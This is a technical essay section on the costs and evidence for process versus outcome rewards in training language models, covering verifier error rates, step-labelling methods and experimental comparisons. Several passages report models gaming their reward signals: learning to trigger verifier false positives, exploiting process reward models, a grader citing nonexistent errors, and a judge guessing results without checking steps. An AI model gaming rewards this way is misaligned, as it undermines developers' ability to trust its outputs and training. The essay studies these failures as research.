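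Rad and colleagues' programming experiments fit the calculation for hard tasks. With J fixed at 0.3, their model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. They advise developers to estimate J early.

The formula treats a and b as fixed, but a verifier can become less accurate as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier working without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong attempts from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Even if it never rejected a correct attempt, its J would fall from 0.68 to 0.17. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A verifier may therefore need to be rebuilt as the model improves, which would repeat the cost of building it.

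### Training with noisy verifiers

Some models learn well despite very noisy rewards. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions, which leaves a J of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% without the noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30% of verdicts, even though J was higher, at 0.4, and the formula predicts only slower learning.

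How the errors are spread also matters. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing every verdict in up to 15% of groups left the best reward within 2 points of a clean run, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Scattered errors affect more of the groups within which GRPO compares attempts. With eight attempts per group, errors in 10% of individual verdicts would put at least one error in 57% of groups.

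Developers also work with limited budgets, so slow learning can mean a worse model. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues with a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Their training settings may explain part of this loss, since restoring a common limit on update size recovered about 6 points in a short test.

Other errors depend on the question. Zhu and colleagues replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. Zhang and colleagues found that weak unit tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The most damaging errors are false positives that the model can learn to trigger, which can ruin training even if they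 are rare at first.

Developers should be cautious about all of this evidence because random rewards, with a J of zero, raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 500 problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains largely disappeared on a newer contest, and other model families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but many of the problems were probably in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so developers using other models have less reason to expect the same tolerance of noise.

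### Paying for accuracy

The improvement that takes the least extra computation usually targets the verifier's most common error. Rule-based checkers err mainly by rejecting correct answers, so TinyV uses a small language model to recheck only the answers that the rules reject. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. Another hybrid gained 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. Greater accuracy on a fixed test doesn't guarantee a similar gain in training. The xVerify checker was far more accurate than the standard program but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

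The developer has to estimate the error rates to know whether an improvement is worth buying. In the legal memo example, if the judge's false-positive rate is about 10%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 memos that are known to be wrong. If half of all memos are wrong, the attorney has to grade about 280 to find that many, at a cost of $84,000. That is far too much to spend on a single task, but spread over 1,000 tasks that use the same judge, it adds only $84 to the $2,400 cost of each rubric, provided that the judge makes similar errors on all of them. The developer should also repeat part of the audit during training, using the model's latest memos, because the judge's error rates may have changed.

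## What it costs to measure a step

An answer key gives the result of a calculation but not the steps that lead to it. To score the steps, a developer can pay people to label them, have a model finish the attempt many times from each one, ask a model to judge them, or work out their scores from outcome labels.

Developers usually label one set of attempts, train a PRM on it and use the PRM to score the rest. This spreads the cost of the labels over many attempts, as with the attorney's rubric. Unlike a rubric, which fits only one task, a PRM can also score attempts at problems that nobody has labelled.

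### Paying people to label steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI collected PRM800K, the best-known set of human step labels. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, and labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step also makes progress. In the badge problem, the line 64 − 16 = 48 would probably be neutral. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because OpenAI didn't want to bias them towards one method.

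At first, labellers compared several versions of each step and could write their own. They spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions, so after about 40,000 labels OpenAI had them read finished solutions and stop at the first mistake. In each of ten rounds, it also used its latest PRM to choose solutions that the PRM rated highly despite their wrong answers, since the PRM must have missed a mistake in each. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions, although retraining the selecting model between rounds brought no further gain.

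Candidates had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them. OpenAI collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. It kept about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, after removing quality checks and steps that labellers couldn't finish. If w is the hourly wage, h the hours per label and κ the share of labels kept, a usable label costs

$$c = \frac{wh}{\kappa}$$

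Suppose a labeller costs $30 an hour and takes 30 seconds per step. Each label then costs 25 cents, each usable label 34 cents, and the whole set about $270,000. If attorneys did the labelling at $600 an hour, the set would cost $5.4 million.

The $270,000 is much easier to afford when spread over a training run. Even a small run of 240 updates with 1,024 attempts each produces about 246,000 attempts, so the cost comes to $1.10 per attempt. By comparison, paying people to check 20 steps of every attempt would cost $5 per attempt.

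Without an answer key, labelling the steps of a solution takes people little more work than labelling its outcome. Lightman and colleagues point out that a reader must look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether the solution is correct.

Harder problems need scarcer experts, as Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found when they built *ProcessBench*, a widely used test of whether models can find mistakes in mathematical solutions. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four sets: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The model being tested has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its score on each set is

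$$F_1 = \frac{2ES}{E+S}$$

where E is the percentage of faulty solutions in which it finds the first mistake and S is the percentage of sound solutions that it passes. A model that passes everything scores 0, because E is 0. The overall score is the average of the four sets.

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics but hesitated over the harder problems, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three annotators had to agree on each solution. If the first three disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth read it. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions, nearly all because no three annotators agreed. Their figures work out to between five and six expert readings for every solution kept.

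### Finishing the attempt many times

Monte Carlo step labelling uses computing power instead of a labeller. A model finishes the attempt k times from each step, and the label depends on whether the final answers match the answer key. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses two versions. A soft label is the share of the k continuations that match, and a hard label is 1 if any of them matches and 0 otherwise.

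Labelling an attempt with T steps takes about T × k continuations. Continuations from later steps are shorter, and the last step needs none. If all steps are equally long, labelling an attempt takes k(T − 1)/2 times as many tokens as generating it. For example, if an attempt has 20 steps of 50 tokens each and k is 8, the first step needs eight continuations of 950 tokens, the second needs eight of 900, and so on. Labelling this 1,000-token attempt takes 76,000 tokens in total.

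Monte Carlo labeling is too expensive to do for every attempt. The labels cost 76 times as much as generation, so by the cost rule they are worthwhile only if r is above 77, even when checking answers is free. The highest r in the earlier table was 20. Developers therefore use Monte Carlo labels mainly to train PRMs.

The labels also measure something other than correctness, namely whether the model can still reach the right answer. Suppose a model working on the badge problem writes 600 × 1/4 = 140. If it rereads its work, it may notice the slip and still reach 320. If each continuation recovers with probability ρ, the wrong step gets a hard label of 1 with probability

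$$1-(1-\rho)^k$$

For ρ = 10%, this probability is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. A model that is better at correcting itself therefore makes more of these errors. Weak models make the opposite error, giving a sound step a 0. If a model finishes correctly from a sound step only 20% of the time, all eight continuations will fail 17% of the time. More continuations make this error rarer but the other one more common.

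In *Math-Shepherd*, hard labels with four continuations agreed with human labels on 86% of 160 steps from GSM8K, and accuracy fell with more continuations. On PRM800K, which has harder problems, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that only 61 to 66.5% of hard labels matched human labels, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. They then had a second model read each successful continuation and count it as a failure if it had succeeded by correcting the step being labeled. This raised accuracy to between 67 and 71%. A PRM trained on the corrected labels scored 44.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 30.4 before the correction. Further rounds of training, which replaced labels that were far from the PRM's own scores, raised this to 57.4.

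In April 2026, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) proposed a way to avoid the continuations in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*. They measure how much a step s raises the probability of the correct answer A to a problem q, compared with M plausible wrong answers Ã:

$$\log\frac{p(A\mid q,s)}{p(A\mid q)}-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde A_m\mid q,s)}{p(\tilde A_m\mid q)}$$

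A good step in the badge problem should make 320 more likely relative to answers such as 340. A model that already has the wrong answers can compute these probabilities without writing anything. Labelling steps this way took 84% less time than Monte Carlo with eight continuations and generated 98% fewer tokens. The resulting PRM also scored higher on ProcessBench, 34.6 compared with 27.7. But both scores are low, and Lee and colleagues used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, not to reward a model in training. When the labels were based on the correct answer alone, without the wrong ones, the PRM ranked steps worse than chance.

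### Asking a model to judge

A language model can also act as a judge, reading a solution and labelling its steps directly. It doesn't need an answer key, so it can work on tasks where Monte Carlo labelling is impossible. Most of the compute goes into generating the judge's output. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, a judge with 4 billion parameters wrote an average of 1,829 tokens per solution when it reasoned before labelling and 48 when it gave only the labels. The reasoning is worth the extra tokens, since it raised the judge's ProcessBench score from 47.5 to 63.8 even before training.

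If those solutions had six or seven steps, like the MATH solutions in ProcessBench, the judge wrote about 280 tokens per step. At that rate, judging the 20-step attempt takes 5,600 tokens, about a fourteenth of what Monte Carlo labelling needs. If the judge costs as much per token as the model in training, and checking answers is free, judging every attempt is worthwhile when r is above about 6.6, close to the 6.7 that the T/ln T formula gives for 20 steps.

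Some general-purpose models judge steps well without further training. OpenAI's o1-mini scores 87.9 on ProcessBench, GPT-5.4-Instruct 79.4 and Claude 4.7 Opus 79.3. An older open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores 61.2, and on Omni-MATH it finds the first mistake in only 37% of faulty solutions.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared human, judge and Monte Carlo labels by training a PRM on each, starting from the same model. The judge and Monte Carlo labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, while the human labels came from PRM800K. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench and on picking the best of eight solutions to a problem, a test scored only on the final answer.

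| Labels used to train the PRM | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Correct answers when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The PRM that was best at finding mistakes was the worst at picking answers. The differences in the last column are small, and a majority vote among the eight solutions scored 66.2%, higher than any PRM. But the reversal makes sense, because a PRM that rejects a correct answer for a faulty step gets no credit for it in the second test. Such answers are common on hard problems. In ProcessBench, the working contained a mistake in 3.5% of correct answers for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

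The human labels come from PRM800K, which contains different solutions, so label quality may not be the only reason they did best on ProcessBench. The comparison between the judge and Monte Carlo is fairer, and its result depends on the difficulty of the problems. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels did better on GSM8K (74.0 compared with 60.9), but the PRM trained on the judge's labels scored about twice as high on OlympiadBench and nearly twice as high on Omni-MATH. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 61.2 itself, well above the 46.5 of the PRM trained on its labels. Replacing a judge with a cheaper PRM can therefore lower accuracy a lot.

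Zhang and colleagues also labelled solutions both ways and kept only those where the two labels agreed on the first mistake. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter reduced training time but increased the tokens needed for labelling. For 20-step solutions, labelling would take about (76,000 + 5,600)/0.4 = 204,000 tokens per solution kept. A larger version, which reduced 3 million solutions to 1.5 million, produced a PRM that scored 73.5.

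### Step scores from outcome labels alone

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, derive step scores from outcome labels that the developer has already bought. Their method, PRIME, trains a second language model to predict whether an attempt is correct. It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), and scores an attempt by how much more probable it is under the second model than under a fixed reference model. The probability of an attempt is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm divides the score among the tokens:

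$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here π_φ is the second model, π_ref is the reference model and β is a constant. Training raises the total for attempts that the verifier accepts and lowers it for those it rejects. Tokens typical of successful attempts therefore tend to get positive scores.

After each batch of attempts, PRIME updates the second model with the verifier's results and adds the token scores to the outcome reward. The extra cost is the computing power for the second model. Cui and colleagues found that PRIME needed 40% as many updates as an outcome reward alone to reach the same reward in training. An r of 2.5 would justify extra computation costing up to 1.5 times as much as generating an attempt, even if outcome checks were free. After 240 updates, PRIME averaged 41.0 on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks,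 compared with 36.9 for the outcome reward alone. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the idea to agents by training the second model on comparisons between two attempts at the same task.

These token scores are much worse at locating mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested a PRM of this kind, which Cui and colleagues had trained only on outcome labels, and it scored 31.2 on ProcessBench. Token scores can still speed up training, because reinforcing tokens that often appear in successful attempts helps on average, whether or not the steps are valid. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found no further gain from adding step labels, possibly because it tested its PRMs by using them to pick among finished solutions, and that test counts only final answers.

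TIPS, the method in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), uses outcome labels to train a judge that writes out its reasoning:

1. The judge receives a problem and an attempt at it, divided into numbered steps.
2. It reasons about the attempt, marks each step valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final answer is correct.
3. It earns a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The step marks don't affect the reward.
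4. GRPO compares several judgements of the same attempt and reinforces every token in the better ones, including the step marks.

A judge that checks the steps well should predict the result correctly more often, so rewarding correct predictions also improves the checking. After training on 3,200 attempts at MATH problems, a judge with 4 billion parameters improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, scoring higher than GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude 4.7 Opus. Implicit scoring like PRIME's reached 26.7 after training on the same number of attempts and 41.5 after training on 197,000.

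The improvement appears to come from the written reasoning. A judge that gave labels without reasoning improved by only 0.7 points, and the score of a model trained to solve problems instead of judging them fell from 63.8 to 62.8. Two annotators with doctoral-level training checked a weaker TIPS judge on 60 solutions. It located the first mistake correctly in 47 and also explained it correctly in 38.

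The paper derives a minimum for how much the judge's reasoning Z must reveal about the true step labels Y:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

I is information and H is uncertainty, both measured in bits. D is whether the final answer is correct, R is what the judge can tell before reasoning, and P_e is how often its prediction is wrong. H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability P_e. The last term is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the judge knew which steps were valid.

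Suppose half of the answers are correct, the judge can't tell which without reasoning, and its predictions are wrong 10% of the time. The first two terms give 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If correct answers contain mistakes as often as they do in ProcessBench's MATH solutions, the last term is at most 0.37 bits, so the reasoning must contain at least 0.16 bits of information about the steps. At the Omni-MATH rate, the last term could be as high as 0.70 bits, which would make the lower bound negative and guarantee nothing. The judge still scored 80.0 on Omni-MATH, so the bound is pessimistic, but it shows why outcome labels give less information about steps when correct answers often contain mistakes.

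TIPS is also less effective on agent tasks, where it raised the judge's accuracy at finding the first bad step only from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent may fail because it never looked for the evidence it needed, and then no single step is clearly wrong. With one weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, predictions of the result improved quickly, but the ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. The model had probably learned to guess the result without checking every step. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for locating mistakes, partly because a PRM trained on pseudo-labels scored very low. TIPS is a strong counterexample in mathematics, but it needs a model that already reasons well.

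### Errors inherited from the outcome

A score derived from outcomes will miss the same errors that the outcome measure misses. In the badge problem, a model that has reduced 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s will usually continue to 320, so the step will get a good Monte Carlo label. Its contrastive score will also be high, because the step makes 320 more likely. TIPS gives a judge the same reward whether or not it spots the invalid cancellation, as long as it predicts that 320 is correct.

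Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the ProcessBench solutions that reach a correct answer through a faulty step. Averaged over the four sets, a PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s Monte Carlo labels found the mistake in 3.8% of these solutions, and the outcome-trained PRM from Cui and colleagues found it in 23.5%. A PRM trained on human labels found it in 38.2%, and one trained on labels on which a judge and Monte Carlo agreed found it in 53.9%.

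In the cost rule, step scores derived from outcomes can reduce n, the number of attempts, by improving credit assignment. They do much less to reduce D, the distortion loss, because they favour whatever the verifier accepts. A developer who uses step scores because the verifier accepts bad work needs a judgement of the steps that doesn't depend on the verifier.

### What stays expensive

The table compares prices for the attempt with 20 steps and 1,000 tokens, assuming that a million generated tokens cost $1.

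| Who or what scores the steps | Work per attempt | Price per step |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller at $30 an hour | 20 labels | 25 cents |
| Monte Carlo, eight continuations | 76,000 tokens | 0.38 cents |
| Judge that reasons first | 5,600 tokens | 0.03 cents |

On these assumptions, Monte Carlo labelling costs about 1/65 as much as labelling by a person, and using a judge costs about 1/900 as much. But the saving from Monte Carlo depends on attempts being short. Each label costs nearly four times as much as generating a whole attempt, so if an agent's attempt costs $10, labelling one step costs about $38, and a person might well charge less.

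A low price doesn't help if the overseer can't tell a good step from a bad one. The ProcessBench annotators could consult reference solutions, which don't exist for an unsolved problem. If an agent proposes deleting an old database, a judge would have to find out whether anyone still uses it, which could take longer than the agent's own work. It can also be unclear how to label a step or where it begins and ends. Cui and colleagues note that a wrong step may help by ruling out an approach, and Zheng and colleagues had to use a language model to divide solutions into comparable steps.

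Reasoning that the model doesn't write down is even harder to measure. People, judges and PRMs can read only the text, while Monte Carlo and contrastive scores measure what a written step leads to, not how the model arrived at it. Asking for smaller steps makes more of the work visible but increases the cost of measuring it. Dividing the same 1,000 tokens into 40 steps instead of 20 would double the cost of Monte Carlo labelling, and any reasoning left unwritten would still go unchecked.

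## What experiments comparing the two have found

Two quantities in the cost rule are hard to know in advance. One is r, the number of attempts that outcome rewards need for each one that process rewards need. The other is D, the loss from rewarding the wrong thing. Experiments can help estimate r and the part of D that comes from faulty working behind correct answers. Most experiments give both kinds of reward the same number of attempts, which favors process rewards because it ignores the cost of scoring the steps. Very few give both the same total budget.

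### Similar answers from worse working

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison on a language task, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model. In their purest outcome method, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those with the right final answer, for up to five rounds. In their purest process method, the same model learned to imitate solutions written by people. In the test, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave its most common answer.

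The outcome method got 23.5% of answers wrong and the process method 22.3%. Annotators then read each model's solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly, and found mistakes in 19.8% of the outcome method's solutions and 11.4% of the process method's. These percentages are rough, ranging from 7.9% to 31.7% for the outcome method and from 4.8% to 18.0% for the process method, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to see the mistake. But the gap was about as wide when a reward model chose the solutions (12.4% compared with 4.4%).

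The two methods started with the same model and problems, but the number of attempts and the spending differed. The outcome method saved labelling by using more computing power. It needed only an answer key, but it generated up to 3.4 million solutions from about 7,100 training problems. The process method generated none in training, but people had to write out every solution.

Another part of the experiment is closer to the choice a developer faces because it involves rewards, not just imitation. Uesato and colleagues further trained the model that had learned by imitation on its own best work, which they identified in three ways. All three methods generated roughly the same amount of text, because the PRM version chose among 96 candidates for each step instead of 96 whole solutions.

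| What identified the best work | Wrong answers, majority vote | Wrong answers, reward model chooses | Faulty working among correct answers, reward model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.3% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Answer key | 20.2% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Reward model trained on outcomes | 17.8% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| PRM trained on human step labels | 17.6% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Here the PRM did no better than the reward model trained on outcomes, although it had needed 9,856 human step labels. This is probably because the outcome-trained model had learned to check steps. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. In school arithmetic, recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that training on outcomes may not teach a model to check steps in other subjects,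 since a wrong step in arithmetic rarely leads to the right answer. It probably also works less well for harder mathematics, where faulty working often ends in a correct answer.

### Picking the best of many solutions

Lightman and colleagues used the harder MATH problems and a version of GPT-4. They had each reward model choose among many finished solutions to a problem, then checked the chosen answer. The reward model trained on steps chose a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote.

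These two reward models had learned from different solutions. The outcome-trained one saw about ten times as many, drawn at random, while most of the PRM's came from the search for convincing wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using the large PRM as a cheap substitute for human labellers. They had a small model write up to 200 solutions to each problem and trained three reward models on the same solutions. The first was trained on the large PRM's marks for each step up to the first mistake, the second only on whether the large PRM had found any mistake, and the third on whether the final answer matched the key.

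The reward model trained on step marks chose best at every size of training set, and the one trained on the answer key chose worst. For a sound solution, step marks give the same information as the large PRM's overall verdict, so their advantage comes from showing where a faulty solution goes wrong. The overall verdict did better than the answer key because the key labels a solution correct even when it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

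Lightman and colleagues consider the overall verdict the fairer outcome baseline because, they argue, MATH exaggerates the problem of false positives. That baseline is reasonable for isolating the value of locating mistakes. But a developer who relies on an answer key also gets its false positives, so the larger gap is the relevant one for them. The comparison held the number of attempts equal, not the spending, and an answer key would let a developer label far more solutions for the same money.

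Lightman and colleagues think the disagreement with Uesato and colleagues comes from the amount of data. In their own results, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels pulled ahead as their number grew. They also write that process supervision in the earlier study needed less data, whereas Uesato and colleagues emphasise that outcome supervision needed less labelling. Both descriptions have some basis. Imitation needed far more human text per question than an answer key. But the PRM learned from 1,560 labelled solutions, while the outcome-trained reward model could draw on 96 solutions to every problem. (The PRM also started from the outcome-trained model's parameters, so it had the benefit of both.)

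OpenAI announced the result as coming from "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", but the model that wrote the solutions had not been trained on those rewards. A reward model that picks among finished solutions scores only what the writing model already produces, and the mistakes it overrates may be rare. But training on its scores makes whatever it overrates more common.

Training on a PRM's scores alone can fail even without such a mistake. *PRPO* (2026) describes a collapse that occurs when early steps score slightly below average and a later one scores above it. If ten early steps each get −0.1 and the step they lead to gets +0.5, the penalties outweigh the reward, and training discourages work that the solution needs. Methods such as *VeriGate* keep the verifier's result in the reward partly because PRMs can be wrong.

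Even when a PRM is used only to choose among solutions, its advantage may not carry over to other subjects. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) trained PRMs with step labels for mathematics only and had them choose among 64 solutions. The PRMs beat outcome-trained models on mathematics. On programming, the smaller PRM did better than its outcome-trained counterpart and the larger one did worse. On science questions, the larger PRM did better than its counterpart and the smaller one did worse.

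### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that rewarding a model for answers that match an answer key could greatly improve its accuracy in mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero from a large base model with GRPO, using one reward for the right result and another for the required format. Training took 10,400 updates, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote.

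DeepSeek also tried PRMs and gave three reasons for abandoning them. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Their correctness is hard to judge, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. A model in training also learns to exploit the PRM, so the developer has to keep retraining the PRM. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions, but in large-scale training their benefit was small relative to the extra computation.

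DeepSeek's account is valuable because it tried the method itself, but it isn't a controlled comparison. The paper reports no accuracy for a model trained with a PRM, and DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't prove the method can't work. DeepSeek also avoided reward models trained on outcomes for these tasks, again because it feared reward hacking. Its experience therefore supports using fixed rules instead of learned judges at least as much as it supports rewarding results instead of steps.

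### Rewarding rigour in proofs

DeepSeek returned to judging the work itself later that year. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted wrong ones as valid. They first trained their proof grader, which awards 0, 0.5 or 1, using grades from mathematical experts. The grader received more reward the closer its grade was to the expert's, so it could be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right low grade while citing errors that weren't there.

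The researchers closed this gap by training another model to check whether the grader's complaints were real and justified the grade, and multiplying the grader's reward by that model's score. The checking model's average quality score for the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades were no less accurate. In the last two rounds of training, repeated automatic grading replaced the human experts entirely.

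The model that writes proofs also has to grade its own work. Apart from a check on format, its reward is

$$0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

where R_Y is the grader's mark for the proof. R_Z is high if the model's own grade is close to the grader's and its criticism is sound. Suppose the proof is worth 0. A model that admits this and explains why can earn 0.24, whereas one that claims a perfect proof earns nothing. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

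The resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest whose best human score was 90. Experts marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on DeepSeek's grader. Producing the proofs took a great deal of grading at test time, starting with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 gradings of each proof, or 4,096 gradings per problem before the first revision.

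Shao and colleagues had no outcome reward for comparison, so their results show that rewarding rigour can work, but not how many attempts it saves. For science questions that do have final answers, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that outcome rewards encourage models to guess an answer and then check it, since a correct guess gets the same reward as a derivation. It leaves testing this in a training experiment to later work.

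### Ten points in a very small model

The July 2026 paper *Reward Granularity in RLVR* also used GSM8K, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each version was trained with GRPO for 580 updates, with 64 problems per update and five attempts at each problem, or about 186,000 attempts per version. The process reward was the share of steps whose calculation matched one in the dataset's worked solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. The model answered 63.7% of problems correctly when trained with this reward and 53.8% when trained with an outcome reward.

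GSM8K comes with worked solutions, so both rewards took almost no compute to calculate, and comparing them at an equal number of attempts was close to comparing them at equal spending. For new problems, someone would have to write those solutions. The process reward also contained more information than the outcome reward, so the ten-point gain partly reflects the information in the worked solutions.

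Mixtures that put 90%, 50% and 10% of the weight on steps gave 61.1%, 57.4% and 49.3%, respectively. The last result is lower than that of the outcome reward alone, which the paper attributes to conflicting signals. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so chance could explain part of the difference.

The paper's own measurements contradict the abstract's claim that the process reward also improved the reasoning. On 45 test questions, the model scored 0.56 for logical soundness before training, 0.40 after training with the outcome reward and 0.22 after training with the process reward. The process-trained model also strayed furthest from the expected number of steps. This makes sense because the process reward gave credit for a line with an expected calculation even if it didn't follow from the line before. The mixture with 90% weight on steps scored 0.60, so a small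 reward for the result may have discouraged aimless steps, though 45 questions are too few to be sure.

An outcome reward can also make some abilities worse. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied how much weight the reward gave to steps while keeping the training budget roughly constant. With no weight on steps, training made the model worse at abductive problems, which ask for the likely cause of an observation. A weight of 20% was enough to undo this decline.

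### Agents on long tasks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested step rewards on agents in October 2026. Their method lists the conditions for completing a task and records which depend on which. A language model reads each finished attempt once and notes where a step meets, breaks or repairs a condition. A fixed formula then measures progress after step t:

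$$\Phi(t) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} S_i(t)\,w_i(t)$$

M is the number of conditions, and S_i is 1 if the agent has met condition i and 0 otherwise. The weight w_i is 1 unless something that condition i depends on is broken. In that case, w_i is e^(−λd), where d is the number of links to the nearest broken condition and λ sets how fast the weight decays. The reward for a step is the change in Φ.

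Suppose an agent has to buy a lotion of a given size, scent and price. Size and scent depend on the type of product, but price doesn't. If the agent has met all four conditions and then swaps the lotion for body wash, the type no longer counts. With λ = 1, size and scent each keep a weight of 0.37 and price keeps 1. Progress falls from 1 to 0.43, so the step earns −0.57. Swapping back earns +0.57, so going back and forth gains nothing. (Most of the published runs cap each reward at 0.3 in either direction.)

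The agents received these step rewards in addition to the outcome reward. The baseline, GiGPO, uses only outcomes but compares actions that different attempts took in the same situation, which lets it assign some credit to individual actions. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, both methods trained for 500 updates. A model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 96.9% of new tasks with step rewards and 86.9% without. The baseline had peaked at update 200, so more attempts after that didn't close the gap.

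With 7 billion parameters, the model scored 98.6% with step annotations and 98.1% without them, which left little room for improvement. Ordinary GRPO scored 87.4% at that size. Better use of outcomes added almost eleven points, and the step annotations added another half point. This fits the argument by Jia and colleagues that much of the weakness of outcome rewards comes from the learning algorithm.

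On WebShop, a simulated online shop, step rewards mainly saved time. With them, the smaller model led the baseline by five points at update 150, but the baseline had caught up by update 200, which suggests an r of about 1.3 or less. On questions that require searching documents, step rewards scored 43.1% after 360 updates and the baseline scored 38.7% after 662, which implies an r of at least 1.8. These test questions came from the training pool, and on separate questions the lead was 2.1 points. An agent rewarded only for progress through the conditions eventually kept searching and never answered, so this gain also needed rewards tied to giving an answer.

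Chen and colleagues compared runs with equal numbers of training updates rather than equal spending, but they also timed the runs. An update on ALFWorld took 340 to 420 seconds with step rewards and 270 to 400 seconds without. Generating the attempts took about three-quarters of that time, so annotation wasn't the bottleneck. For the smaller model, they sent only failed attempts to the annotator, and calls fell from about 116 per update to 14 as the agent improved. An annotator with 8 billion parameters worked as well as the larger one used to train it. The main weakness is that the ALFWorld results come from single training runs, so luck may account for some of the ten-point difference.

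### What happens at equal spending

Few comparisons count all the computing that each method uses. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide the computing budget into generating attempts, updating the model and running the reward model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics with five kinds of reward, using roughly the same total computing for each, then tested it on 250 questions each from GSM8K and MATH.

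| Reward | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 70.8% |
| Final answer and format | 69.8% |
| Partial credit by rules | 70.2% |
| Cheap imitation of a PRM | 70.8% |
| PRM with 7 billion parameters | 71.4% |

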